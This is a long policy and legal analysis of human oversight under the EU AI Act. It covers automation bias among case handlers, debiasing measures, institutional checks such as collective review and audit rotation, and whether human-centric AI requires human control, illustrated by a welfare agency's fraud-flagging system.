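Experiments with warned overseers suggest that awareness of a bias does not reliably prevent it. A lighter caseload could reduce the bias without teaching case handlers anything about it, but it would then fall outside the literal wording, "remain aware". Laux and Ruschemeier think this cautious phrase may reflect how unsettled the science is. They still think that, because oversight must be effective, providers and deployers must take proportionate measures supported by evidence if awareness is not enough. Courts may not go that far, since the legislator could have written "reduce" instead.

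The clause also mentions only the provider, though the bias arises among the deployer's staff. The table compares some of the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier list with the duties in the Act.

| Possible cause | Who can change it | Duty in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the screen and presentation of the flag | Provider | Article 14(4)(b) |
| Information about the bias in the instructions | Provider | Article 14(4)(b) |
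| The overseer's training | Mainly the deployer | "Training" in Article 26(2) |
| Workload and working environment | Deployer | At most "necessary support" in Article 26(2) |
| Whether she answers for the outcome | Deployer | None that is explicit |
| Tiredness or lack of conscientiousness | Deployer in part, through shifts and selection | At most Article 26(2) |

Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) in the light of Article 14 and conclude that deployers must also enable their staff to be aware of automation bias, as far as the deployers control its causes. They consider this reading plausible but concede that Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Until a court confirms this reading, an agency that deploys an AI system could argue that the provider is responsible for warning the agency's staff.

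Article 6(3) exempts certain Annex III systems from the high-risk class, and therefore from the oversight duty in Article 14. These include some systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies, but automation bias may lead people to follow a system even if the provider did not intend that. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that a provider claiming the exemption should first have to address automation bias, as described in Article 14(4)(b).

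### How hard a biased decision is to prove

A claimant who believes that her case handler simply followed the machine can show that the flag was wrong and that the case handler confirmed it. That doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful person might have made the same mistake. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, a bias usually shows only across many decisions, while a court normally sees only one or a few cases. Re-enacting the agency's process as an experiment would probably cost too much. No standard test for automation bias exists yet, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious associations predicts what people do.

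Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions. An expert could read the information the company supplied about the bias and check the time stamps in the logs. If the case handler confirmed forty flags in a row at twelve seconds each, the expert could say with some confidence that she had not read the files, even without knowing which flags were wrong. The Act's record-keeping duties are therefore important to claimants. Because the science is uncertain, judges would probably also look closely at the experts' credentials and employers.

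For questions of fairness, it may be impossible to say what the unbiased decision would have been. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, the provider of a hiring system declares it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably call the outcome fair. The provider's threshold does not bind her, because she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, in which courts have so far relied more on context and intuition than on statistics.

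Even if the provider and deployer comply fully with Article 14(4)(b) and Article 26(2), a court following the reasoning in SCHUFA could still find that the flag was the real decision about the claimant and apply Article 22 of the GDPR.

### What standards could add

Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people and AI interact, including all relevant biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with new findings on the causes of these biases and remedies for them. The best measure would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for such an expensive duty. They suggest a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists instead. The draft standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, so the drafters have not ruled testing out.

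A clause on the state of research would keep the standard from becoming outdated. But it would fit badly with the Commission's wish for clear requirements and reproducible tests, because each company would have to judge for itself what the research requires. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the evidence is also inconclusive on whether inexperience, mental load and other suspected factors consistently contribute to automation bias, and the effect of time pressure may vary with the task. A checklist based on verified causes might be short today, but it would still be better than a notice in the manual, provided that someone is responsible for revising it.

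### Which debiasing measures work?

The simplest measure against automation bias is to tell people to be careful. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this, with 61 participants in a laboratory and 70 online. Participants sorted abstract figures or judged whether pictures were real or fake, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. For part of the second session, the advice became much worse. Some participants had been told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, while others had received only neutral information.

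The sceptical instruction made performance worse. After the advice deteriorated, participants in both groups reported more trust in it and less distrust. The tasks were very different from handling benefit claims and the advice was simulated, so the result does not prove that warnings harm case handlers. But it gives companies reason to doubt that a warning on the login screen would satisfy Article 14(4)(b).

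Sterz and colleagues report seemingly inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them the system's confidence level.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In other research, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The researcher in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. For the agency, "the address on the claim differs from the one in the population register" is a useful explanation because a case handler can check it in a minute. A list of forty weighted factors would not help her find a mistake quickly.

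Making people think before they can accept the advice works better. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. One example, from *Trusting the Tool* (2026), is asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *AI Watchdog* concludes that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in tasks with a single decision. But in an experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, with 373 participants, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

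*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users often found the most effective of these measures frustrating or cumbersome, and warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and lower performance. If the agency hides the fraud score until the case handler has recorded her own view, it has to give her time to form one. Otherwise, with eighty files a day, she may start typing "suspicious" in every box just to see the score.

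A simpler change is to adjust how much work each choice takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends friction, such as an extra click, to slow users down at critical points. Together, these suggest adding the extra step to confirming a flag, or at least making both choices equally laborious. An agency that demands written reasons only for dropping a flag makes it more work to overrule the AI than to agree with it.

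Planting deliberate errors, as the Spanish authority AESIA recommends, is a well-established way to measure whether people notice mistakes. Goulas and colleagues used planted errors for that purpose, but did not test whether planting them regularly keeps overseers alert over months. It might, since errors would be less rare and case handlers would learn how they had done. But staff could also come to see the exercise as a trap and drop flags too freely, and the catch rate for planted errors would not show this. To check for it, the agency would need a second team to re-examine a sample of the dropped flags and count how many of those flags were justified.

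## How can oversight be organised so that trust in it is deserved?

An agency will plant errors and re-examine dropped flags only if it wants to know how often its case handlers fail, and it has some reasons not to want to know. A named case handler reassures claimants whether or not she catches errors, and the agency can blame her if the press reports a wrongful suspension.

### Trust without good reason

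Trust is an attitude, a claimant's willingness to rely on the agency's oversight. Trustworthiness is a quality of the oversight itself that would give her good reason to rely on it. She may trust a clerk who never reads the files and distrust a careful one.

Laux cites an online experiment, published by Aoki in 2021, in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told that a human was in the loop. If the oversight does not work, this trust is misplaced and may harm them. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence for this kind of reassurance but limited evidence that human oversight reduces risk. People tend to assume that a human can explain the decision, consider their circumstances, change her mind and answer for mistakes. The agency can check each of these assumptions. If the software does not show the case handler why it flagged a claim, she cannot explain the flag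 to the claimant. If her manager reinstates every flag she drops, persuading her does not help the claimant.

The AI Act aims to increase the use of AI as well as make it safe. Laux notes that regulators treat trust as an end in itself, because people who trust a technology are more likely to use it. Appointing a visible overseer can produce that trust at a fraction of the cost of making oversight effective, so providers and deployers have a reason to do no more than that.

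The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against this false sense of security. One of its examples is the algorithm that the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

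### Blame for the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an overseer who takes the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator protects the system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash. The safety operator who answered in court for the Uber crash had time to brake, but a case handler with six minutes per file may have had no realistic chance of finding the error she is later blamed for.

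Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, closely resembles the welfare agency's case. It compared tax records with the income benefit recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. Disciplining those employees would not have changed the targets.

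The EDPS therefore recommends that every failure lead to an analysis of its causes. If a case handler confirms a wrong flag, the agency should ask how many files she had that day, whether the screen showed the date of the record, and what had happened to colleagues who dropped flags. The agency can fairly hold her responsible only to the extent that it gave her the time, information and authority to correct the mistake. If she had all three and did not bother, the analysis does not excuse her.

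### Green's alternative: justify the system first

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which appeared as a journal article in 2022, surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The argument has four steps:

1. A law requires people to oversee an algorithm because the algorithm may be wrong or biased.
2. People are mostly unable to do what the law expects of them.
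3. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, so governments adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.
4. When the system causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can point to the overseer.

Whether weak oversight helps or harms claimants depends on the third step. If the welfare agency would have bought the software anyway, even weak oversight may save some claimants from a wrongful suspension. But if the promise of a human reviewer persuaded a doubtful ministry to approve the purchase, that oversight has exposed every claimant to a system the ministry might have refused. The experiments on overseers support the second step better than the third, which concerns how governments make decisions.

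Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. In the first stage, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and support its form of human oversight with empirical evidence. If no evidence exists, the agency should produce it by testing how people and the algorithm work together. In the second stage, the agency must submit its justification to democratic public review, and it may adopt the algorithm only with approval.

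The welfare agency would first have to explain why it needs software to select claims, when it could check a random sample or hire more staff. It could then test its case handlers on closed claims for which a second team had established the correct outcome, so nobody would lose income during the trial. A parliamentary committee could hear claimants' organisations, examine the results and refuse permission.

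The impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act is similar but demands much less. The agency has to describe how it will implement oversight, but it doesn't have to prove that the oversight works. It also has to notify the authority of the results, without needing to wait for approval. The EDPS's position is closer to Green's. It wants institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, to complement human oversight, and it wants the law to ban systems that violate fundamental rights.

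Public approval may not protect people whom the state suspects of benefit fraud, because they are rarely popular and an elected committee may accept many wrongful suspensions to save money. Review before deployment therefore needs limits that a majority cannot waive and that courts can enforce.

### Institutionalised distrust

Laux builds on Green's proposal with an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who described a "paradox of democracy". Democracies hold elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions because officials may be incompetent or abuse their office. These precautions give citizens a form of insurance, so they can risk trusting officials they do not know. Similarly, a claimant cannot judge whether her case handler is careful, but she could reasonably trust the agency if its rules made it likely that somebody would notice a careless one. This trust is institutional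 because it rests on the organisation's checks rather than one employee's character.

Sztompka listed twelve democratic principles that build distrust into institutions. Laux condenses them into six for the oversight of AI, mainly in public bodies.

**Justification** covers the decision to use AI and the competence of the people who oversee it. Laux accepts Green's call for evidence and would also test the effect of incentives. The agency would measure how many wrong flags its case handlers catch, and whether they catch fewer when their team has a target for recovering money.

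**Periodical mandates** limit how long someone may serve as an auditor or reviewer. An auditor whom the software company chooses and pays may be lenient to win the next contract. The agency's external auditor could change every four years, but each new one would need time to learn the system. Laux therefore suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence.

**Collective decisions** guard against the bad motives or errors of one person. The criminologist John Braithwaite gives the example of a jury, which has twelve members partly because some jurors may be corruptible. At the agency, several case handlers would have to consider a suspension before it took effect. Laux finds the Act's two-person rule for biometric identification poorly explained. He argues that if the rule is meant to improve judgement, it should require a third person, because two are almost always too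 few for their errors to cancel out.

To see how much the voting rule matters, suppose again that 500 of 10,000 flags are wrong, that each case handler drops 40% of the wrong flags and 3% of the justified ones, and that the handlers make their mistakes independently.

| Who can drop a flag | Wrong flags dropped | Justified flags dropped | Total errors | Harm if a missed error counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
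| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
| One case handler | 200 | 285 | 585 | 1,785 |
| Either of two | 320 | 561 | 741 | 1,461 |
| Two, if both agree | 80 | 9 | 429 | 2,109 |
| A majority of three | 176 | 25 | 349 | 1,645 |

Three people make the fewest errors, as Laux would expect. But two do the least harm if either can drop a flag and missed errors count heavily. The two-person rule for biometrics works this way, because either person can block an identification by refusing to confirm it. A pair can therefore be a sensible choice when the aim is to protect the person affected.

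These gains shrink if the reviewers influence each other. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows the other's answer. Parallel review fits the calculation better, but two people looking at the same misleading screen may still make the same mistake.

**Limited competence of institutions** means limited powers, in the legal sense of "competence". No single body should design the system, run it, audit it and decide complaints about it. The agency's fraud department, for instance, should not hear appeals against its own suspensions. Laux wants several audit and review bodies with similar technical skill, so that each can check the others, and thinks competition between them could help. Competition could also weaken oversight if companies are free to choose the most lenient auditor, a problem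 that rotation is meant to solve.

**Justiciability and accountability** give people a way to enforce their rights. When Laux wrote, critics objected that the Commission's proposal gave individuals no means of redress. Article 85 of the final Act lets individuals complain to the market surveillance authority. A claimant could complain to that authority, appeal to an official outside the fraud department, and go to court.

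Laux also raises the possibility of holding overseers personally liable. This would change little for a doctor, who already answers for negligence, but it would make a case handler with eighty files a day legally responsible for errors she has little time to catch, putting her in a moral crumple zone created by law. It would be fairer to make the agency liable, since it sets her workload.

**Transparency**, in Laux's sense, applies to the oversight as well as to the AI. The public should learn, in terms a layperson can follow, whether human involvement is real or only apparent, whether the overseers themselves rely on AI, and how they performed in tests. The agency might currently tell people in its letters that a member of staff has reviewed the decision. Under this principle, it could add that staff spend about six minutes on each file and missed six in ten wrong flags in last year's test.

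### Working conditions

Laux's principles concern institutions more than the working day of an overseer. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more concrete. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, as a tool for assessing themselves and not as a formal test of compliance. At the welfare agency, its main points would mean the following:

- Case handlers have a maximum number of files per shift and do no other work while they review flags.
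- Any of them can halt the whole system if she suspects a general fault, without fear of reprisal.
- A second person independently reviews decisions with a high impact. The EDPS gives the withdrawal of funds as an example, which is close to suspending a benefit.
- A documented procedure settles disagreements between reviewers, if necessary by involving senior management.
- The agency records every override and audits a fixed share of its decision logs, for instance 10%, including claims that the system cleared.
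- Case handlers regularly decide some claims without the software and rotate between tasks, so that the work does not become automatic.

People with the power to halt the system need protection from reprisal, because formal authority can have little effect in practice. According to the EDPS, some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited clerks from changing the computer's profiles, although the clerks officially had the power to do so.

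The checklist also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until it is fixed. If the agency's case handlers rightly drop a third of all flags, the software is performing badly, even though the handlers are doing their job well.

### Do judges make better overseers?

Judges have the authority, legal training and job security that case handlers often lack, but professional independence may not be enough for effective oversight. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines what happens when a court makes judges responsible for overseeing the high-risk decision support systems they use, by reviewing each output and deciding whether to follow it. Banks considers the judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, and concludes that the task is too big for them alone. The paper proposes a different way of involving judges that is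 meant to satisfy the Act and protect judicial values more reliably.

The Act suggests one reason for this difficulty. It requires the deployer, an institution such as the court administration, to monitor the system, which takes an overview of many cases. A judge can ignore a risk score that looks wrong for one defendant, but she cannot tell from her own cases whether the system overstates the risk for a whole group.

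Monitoring whether oversight works could threaten a judge's independence. The court administration would want to know how often each judge departs from the AI system's advice, and a judge who knows that it is counting may feel pressure to conform. The court could reduce this pressure by reporting figures only for the court as a whole and letting a panel that includes judges examine them.

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) also argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, because they may lack full control over the systems. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that help design the systems and review their use. For the welfare agency, this suggests that giving case handlers a judge's independence would protect them from their managers but would not give them time, statistics or any influence over the software.

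### Costs, delays and doubts

All these proposals cost money. Reading 10,000 flagged files at six minutes each takes one person 1,000 hours. Having three people read every file takes 3,000 hours, and trials and external audits add more. The agency can limit the expense by reserving the extra readings for the decisions that do the most harm. If the first reader proposes to suspend payment in 2,000 cases, sending only those to two more people adds 400 hours instead of 2,000. This would miss none of the wrongful suspensions, but it would no longer catch justified flags that the first reader had dropped. If the software saves money only if nobody checks its flags properly, the agency has a poor case for using it.

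More checks also take longer. For existing benefits, the agency can keep paying until the review is complete, so the delay costs the agency money but doesn't leave the claimant without income. A new applicant who needs emergency help has no existing payments to continue, so one quick review before payment and a second afterwards may protect her better than three reviews beforehand.

Responsibility can be diluted when several people share it, as with the two overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. An analysis of causes can also dilute it if the analysis always concludes that "the system" failed. Both problems are manageable if every reviewer records her own decision before seeing anyone else's, and if one senior official answers for the whole arrangement, including the workload.

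Sceptics can also point to a regress, in which a second team checks the case handlers, an auditor checks the second team, and somebody has to audit the auditor. The extra levels need not add much work, since each can check a sample. If the second team rereads 5% of the 10,000 files and the auditor rereads a tenth of those, they add only 550 readings. The chain also does not need an infallible body at the top, because Laux's bodies check one another, and claimants, courts and journalists can challenge all of them. But this answer fails where every level relies on the same faulty information. If the case handler, the second team and the auditor all use an outdated address register, they will all confirm the same wrong flag. At least one check should therefore use an independent source, such as a phone call to the claimant.

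There is little evidence that these designs work. Laux reasoned about the likely effects of the six principles but did not measure them. He expects all of them to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure about competence, which rotation might even reduce. Sztompka's theory concerns trust in whole societies, so it may not apply to a benefits office. The EDPS adds that institutionalised distrust might fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. For example, three case handlers who all believe that the agency exists to catch cheats will not correct one another. The EDPS cites the JRC's experiment, in which professionals tended to put their employer's interests above fairness.

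The evidence for ordinary human oversight is no better, though, and Laux's first principle requires the agency to test whatever it introduces. The agency could try the arrangement in one office first, compare that office's wrongful suspensions with those of a similar office, and extend the arrangement only if it helps.

It is even less certain that better oversight would raise public trust. Claimants who learn that staff miss six in ten wrong flags will probably trust the agency less than those who only know that a human is involved. By Laux's standard this lower trust is progress, because he wants trust to be well placed, but it would disappoint anyone who supports human oversight mainly to get people to accept AI.

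### What a product standard can require

In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) criticises both laws for not adequately covering how to integrate overseers into governance frameworks. A harmonised standard can fill only part of that gap, because it addresses providers and should regulate the product, not the organisation that uses it.

Laux wants the standards to require disclosure of how overseers perform. A provider can disclose this for the people in its own tests, but it cannot know how the agency's staff will perform in two years. The table shows who could supply each of the main elements.

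| Element | A standard for providers can require | The deployer has to supply | Only law can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that oversight works | Tests with suitable participants, with results in the instructions | Tests with its own staff and claims | Proof and public approval before use |
| Time for review | A statement of how long a proper check takes | Enough staff and a limit on files | An enforceable minimum |
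| Several reviewers | Screens that hide one reviewer's answer from the other | The reviewers and a voting rule | A duty to use more than one person |
| Power to halt the system | A working stop function | Permission to use it | Protection from reprisals |
| Independent audit | Logs that an outsider can understand | Access, and action on the findings | Independence and rotation of auditors |
| Appeals | A record of why the system flagged a claim | Officials who can restore payment | A right to a hearing and access to a court |

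The instructions for use connect the first two columns, because the agency has to follow them. If the company's tests show that case handlers miss far more errors above forty files a day, and the company writes that limit into the instructions, the agency has to respect it. But the limit makes the product more expensive to use than a competitor's product that permits eighty. A standard could remove this disadvantage by requiring every provider to test for such a limit and state it.

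Authorities can also give guidance directly to deployers. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes guidance for organisations that use algorithms to make significant decisions about individuals. Under this guidance, human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out. The guidance concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, but an agency could apply the same advice to its oversight under the AI Act.

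Even if the software company follows the finished standard in full, the resulting presumption of conformity will not show that the agency has enough case handlers or listens to them.

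## Does human-centric design require humans to stay in control?

The AI Act is meant to promote "human-centric" AI, but it does not define the term, and its recitals support more than one answer to whether humans must stay in control. Many people take the term to mean that they must. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, claims that every framework for governing AI rests on this premise, and gives the Act as an example.

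### What "human-centric" means in the Act

Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes (European Commission, *Article 1*, consolidated text). The phrase remains in the amended Act, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Recital 1 repeats the phrase without explaining it.

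Recital 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) comes closest to a definition of "human-centric". It says AI should be "a tool for people", with the ultimate aim of improving their well-being. Some tools, such as smoke alarms, are useful because they act without waiting for anyone's permission, so the word "tool" suggests human control but doesn't require it. A tool can also obey its user and still harm other people. For example, software that did exactly what a welfare agency's fraud department wanted might make claimants' lives much worse.

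Recital 27 expressly mentions control. It restates the seven principles of the 2019 expert group and explains "human agency and oversight" to mean AI that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and "can be appropriately controlled and overseen by humans". Because the recital lists control alongside oversight, it could suggest that oversight alone is not enough and that human-centric AI requires control. But "can be" describes a possibility, "appropriately" leaves the degree open, and the recital calls the principles non-binding. The recital also presents all seven principles, including safety and fairness, as contributing to human-centric AI, and the six besides human agency and oversight would add little if "human-centric" simply meant "under human control".

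The expert group, as quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, says AI systems should support human autonomy and decision-making and "the user's agency". At the welfare agency, the user is the case handler, so supporting the user's agency does little for the claimant. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online text about assessing AI systems, goes further than the Act and describes the human-centric approach as protecting rights and dignity by keeping a human in the loop. Sterz and colleagues quote a broader definition from Lena Enqvist, in which human-centric technology meets human needs, safeguards individual rights and increases well-being. Under that definition, human control is at most a means to these ends.

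### Human-centred design in ISO 9241-210

Engineers used a similar term before the EU did. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019) defines human-centred design as an approach that "aims to make interactive systems more usable" by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge from ergonomics. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2025. The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because it covers people affected by a system, such as claimants, as well as those who use it, such as case handlers.

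The standard does not assign control to anyone. Clause 5.6, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023), covers how to divide functions between people and technology. Under the clause, designers should compare people and technology on factors such as reliability, speed, accuracy, flexibility, cost, safety and user satisfaction. A note adds that in safety-critical systems effectiveness can be more important than users' preferences. A company could therefore follow the clause and automate a task completely because the software does it better.

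However, under the clause, designers should not automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Representative users should generally help decide what to automate, and the tasks left to people should form a set that is "meaningful as a whole". The job of the clerk who confirms eighty flags a day without reading the files fails this test, although no investigation starts without her confirmation. Giving a person formal control is therefore not enough to make a design human-centred in ISO's sense. The standard is about usability and does not cover health or safety in detail, so it doesn't determine what the agency owes claimants.

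### The argument for control

The case for control can be put in three steps:

1. Human-centric AI must respect people's autonomy and dignity, and somebody must be accountable for what it does.
2. This is possible only if a person can determine the outcome.
3. Human-centric AI therefore requires human control.

Recital 27 supports the first step, since it names dignity and autonomy and lists accountability among the seven principles. The main objection is that respecting a value doesn't always mean putting it first. An agency can respect a claimant's privacy and still check her income, as long as it has a good reason and looks no further than it needs to. It might respect her autonomy and dignity in the same qualified way while letting software decide some questions.

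The second step is harder to defend, and its strength depends on the value in question.

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) offers the best defence of the dignity argument for human control. It argues that conscience not only helps people judge what is right but also makes them spend time on decisions that could seriously harm someone. A machine feels no such pressure, so handing it these decisions "seems like cheating", and treating their moral weight as irrelevant is dehumanising. Like the Holy See's objection to letting machines decide over life and death, this objection would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

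But the argument from conscience works only if the person who decides feels that weight. A case handler with six minutes per file may not, and the clerk certainly doesn't. Respect for dignity can also require less than human control. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that automated systems should not decide alone on matters such as credit, employment, criminal justice or access to essential services, and that humans should keep the "final say or review". A review may only let a person correct the outcome later.

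The accountability argument for human control is that nobody can fairly answer for an outcome that nobody could have changed. Sterz and colleagues make causal power a condition of moral responsibility for this reason. But the person with that power need not be the one at the screen. The agency's director can answer for a wrongful refusal if she chose the software, set its limits and could have withdrawn it. A nominal decision-maker can even make accountability worse. The EDPS warns that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes tenant-screening products that disqualified applicants without giving the property manager the details he needed to decide for himself. He might formally choose the tenant, but it would be unfair to put all the blame on him.

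Human control affects the autonomy of officials and claimants differently. A case handler has more freedom in her work if she may depart from the software's output, but a claimant does not become more autonomous merely because an official decides her case instead of a program. The claimant gains more autonomy from knowing the rules in advance and being able to object.

A person with the final say may still not be exercising her own judgement. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people agreed with a group that was plainly wrong, to a series of moral dilemmas. The 165 participants saw answers from a human majority, from an AI model that answered briefly, or from an AI model that also explained its choices. The answers always contradicted generally accepted moral norms. The model that gave reasons influenced participants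 about as much as the human majority did. This gives some reason to doubt that having the final say is enough to protect human moral judgement, although the study doesn't show that officials would behave this way with real claimants.

The World Economic Forum piece raises a related problem. A law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but it can't guarantee that someone out of practice will still know when to. Supporters of human control could accept this and reply that control is worth the effort of keeping people in practice.

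### The argument that control can harm people

The opposing argument also starts from the Act's recitals:

1. Human-centric AI aims at people's well-being and the protection of their rights.
2. In some tasks, human intervention makes outcomes worse for them.
3. In those tasks, human control is contrary to the aim.

Recital 6 supports the first step because it makes well-being the ultimate aim. The experiments in which people working with an AI system did worse than the system alone support the second step. Laux adds that designers of computer systems commonly consider when it is best to keep people out of the loop. According to Sterz and colleagues, critics find it ironic that the people who oversee an AI system are the ones whose imperfections it is supposed to overcome.

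Limiting a person's choices can sometimes improve decisions while keeping her involved. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the system gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the system decides by itself. If it has several, a person chooses. In certain tasks, people and the system together were more accurate when people could choose only from that set. At the agency, the software might rule out "refuse" and let the case handler choose between "pay" and "ask for documents". She would have less control than before, but the claimant might be better off.

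One reply is that accuracy isn't the only value, and that being heard by a person may be among the rights that human-centric AI protects. If so, a process can produce fewer errors and still treat people worse. But suppose the software, deciding alone, would wrongly refuse 20 of 1,000 applicants, while case handlers without software would wrongly refuse 30. Requiring a person to take every decision would then deprive ten more people of a benefit they were entitled to, and they might not think a human decision was worth that loss.

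The agency could also let the software decide and offer a hearing with an official to everyone who is refused. If half of the 20 wrongly refused applicants ask for a hearing and the official corrects 80% of their cases, eight receive the benefit and 12 remain wrongly refused. In this example, an automated decision followed by a human hearing does better than either a human decision or software alone. The result depends on how many people ask for a hearing, and those people have to wait for their money.

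Another reply is that people may be better than software at judging unusual cases, as Sterz and colleagues note, even if they are worse on average. An agency could therefore let software make the routine decisions and send the unusual cases to people. This works when the software assigns low confidence to an unusual case, because it can then pass the case on. It fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, for example about a woman who has kept the address of her shelter out of the records.

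The strongest objection to the argument against human control is that people are needed to establish that the software does better. They have to decide what counts as a good outcome, test the system, retest it when the population or the rules change, and withdraw it if it gets worse. If software did all of this, nobody would have reason to rely on the claim that human intervention does harm. The argument can therefore justify removing people from individual decisions, but only if people control the system as a whole.

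### Is there a claim to a human decision?

Some supporters of human control argue that anyone facing a serious decision is entitled to have a human make it, whether or not humans decide better, just as a defendant is entitled to a trial even if the police are certain of her guilt. The law recognises such entitlements in some cases. *Blaming Humans and Machines* notes that defendants in bail decisions have a right to be heard by a competent human judge, so leaving those decisions entirely to an algorithm may be illegal.

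There is little evidence on whether people want a human to make decisions, but it gives some idea of their reasons. In the laboratory study *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), participants thought aloud about algorithmic decisions in several scenarios. Many first reacted to the indignity or "weirdness" of the decisions. One called them impersonal, and another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". The study suggests that people may judge algorithms by how the decision-maker treats them (interactional justice) as well as by what they receive.

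*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study with participants in Germany and Finland, found similar attitudes. Participants described AI as emotionless and mechanical, and saw it as poorly suited to complex moral judgements. Their objections varied with the decision. One German participant, discussing a system that judged job applicants within two or three minutes, wanted to know more about how the system worked if the task was complex. This fits an argument the study cites from legal scholarship, that governments can't automate policies that require human discretion.

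These studies are useful for understanding what people find wrong with automated decisions, but neither is a poll, so they do not show what share of Europeans would want a human decision. The attitudes also date from before people used conversational AI every day. Neither study measured how many extra errors participants would accept in exchange for a human decision, which is the choice the agency might face. Venerina and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the idea that only humans may acceptably make moral decisions. But their experiment measured whether people's answers moved towards the AI's answers, and someone can be influenced by an AI's reasons yet still object to an AI sentencing a relative.

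Preferring a human decision-maker also does not by itself entitle people to one. If most people preferred officials of their own nationality, the agency would have no duty to provide them. The reasons behind the preference are more persuasive. People want someone to listen to their circumstances, give reasons and be open to changing the decision. A hearing with an official who can reverse a refusal could satisfy these wishes, so they support a claim to human consideration more clearly than a claim that a human must make the initial decision. The dignity objection from *The Technology of Outrage* does support the claim to a human initial decision, because on that view a person is wronged when a machine makes the decision, even if an official reverses it the next day. The objection is most plausible for decisions that condemn a person or gravely affect her life.

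### Whose control, and over what?

Both arguments are about "human control", but different people or bodies may control each output, the limits within which the system works, or the decision to use the system at all. The table shows what this could mean at the welfare agency.

| Who holds control | Over each output | Over the system's limits | Over whether to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the case handler) | Confirms or drops a flag | Helps to test new settings | Sets the system aside in a particular case |
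| Organisation (the agency) | Requires a signature for each suspension | Sets the fraud threshold | Buys or withdraws the software |
| Affected person (the claimant) | Contests a suspension | Takes part in user tests | Asks for an assessment without AI, if the law allows it |
| Public | Has courts review individual cases | Has parliament forbid the use of some data | Has parliament authorise or ban the system |

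Someone who controls one part of a system may have no control over another. The clerk can drop any flag but has no influence on the threshold, and her director can withdraw the software but may never see an individual claim. Giving one person more control can also leave someone else with less. If parliament decides that a late form is not grounds for suspension, a case handler who suspends claimants for late forms anyway takes power from the public. Strict limits built into the software would reduce the case handler's control and increase parliament's.

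Recital 73 covers more than one of these levels. The built-in constraints it describes keep the system within limits people set beforehand. The system should also be "responsive to the human operator" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*), which gives the operator power during use.

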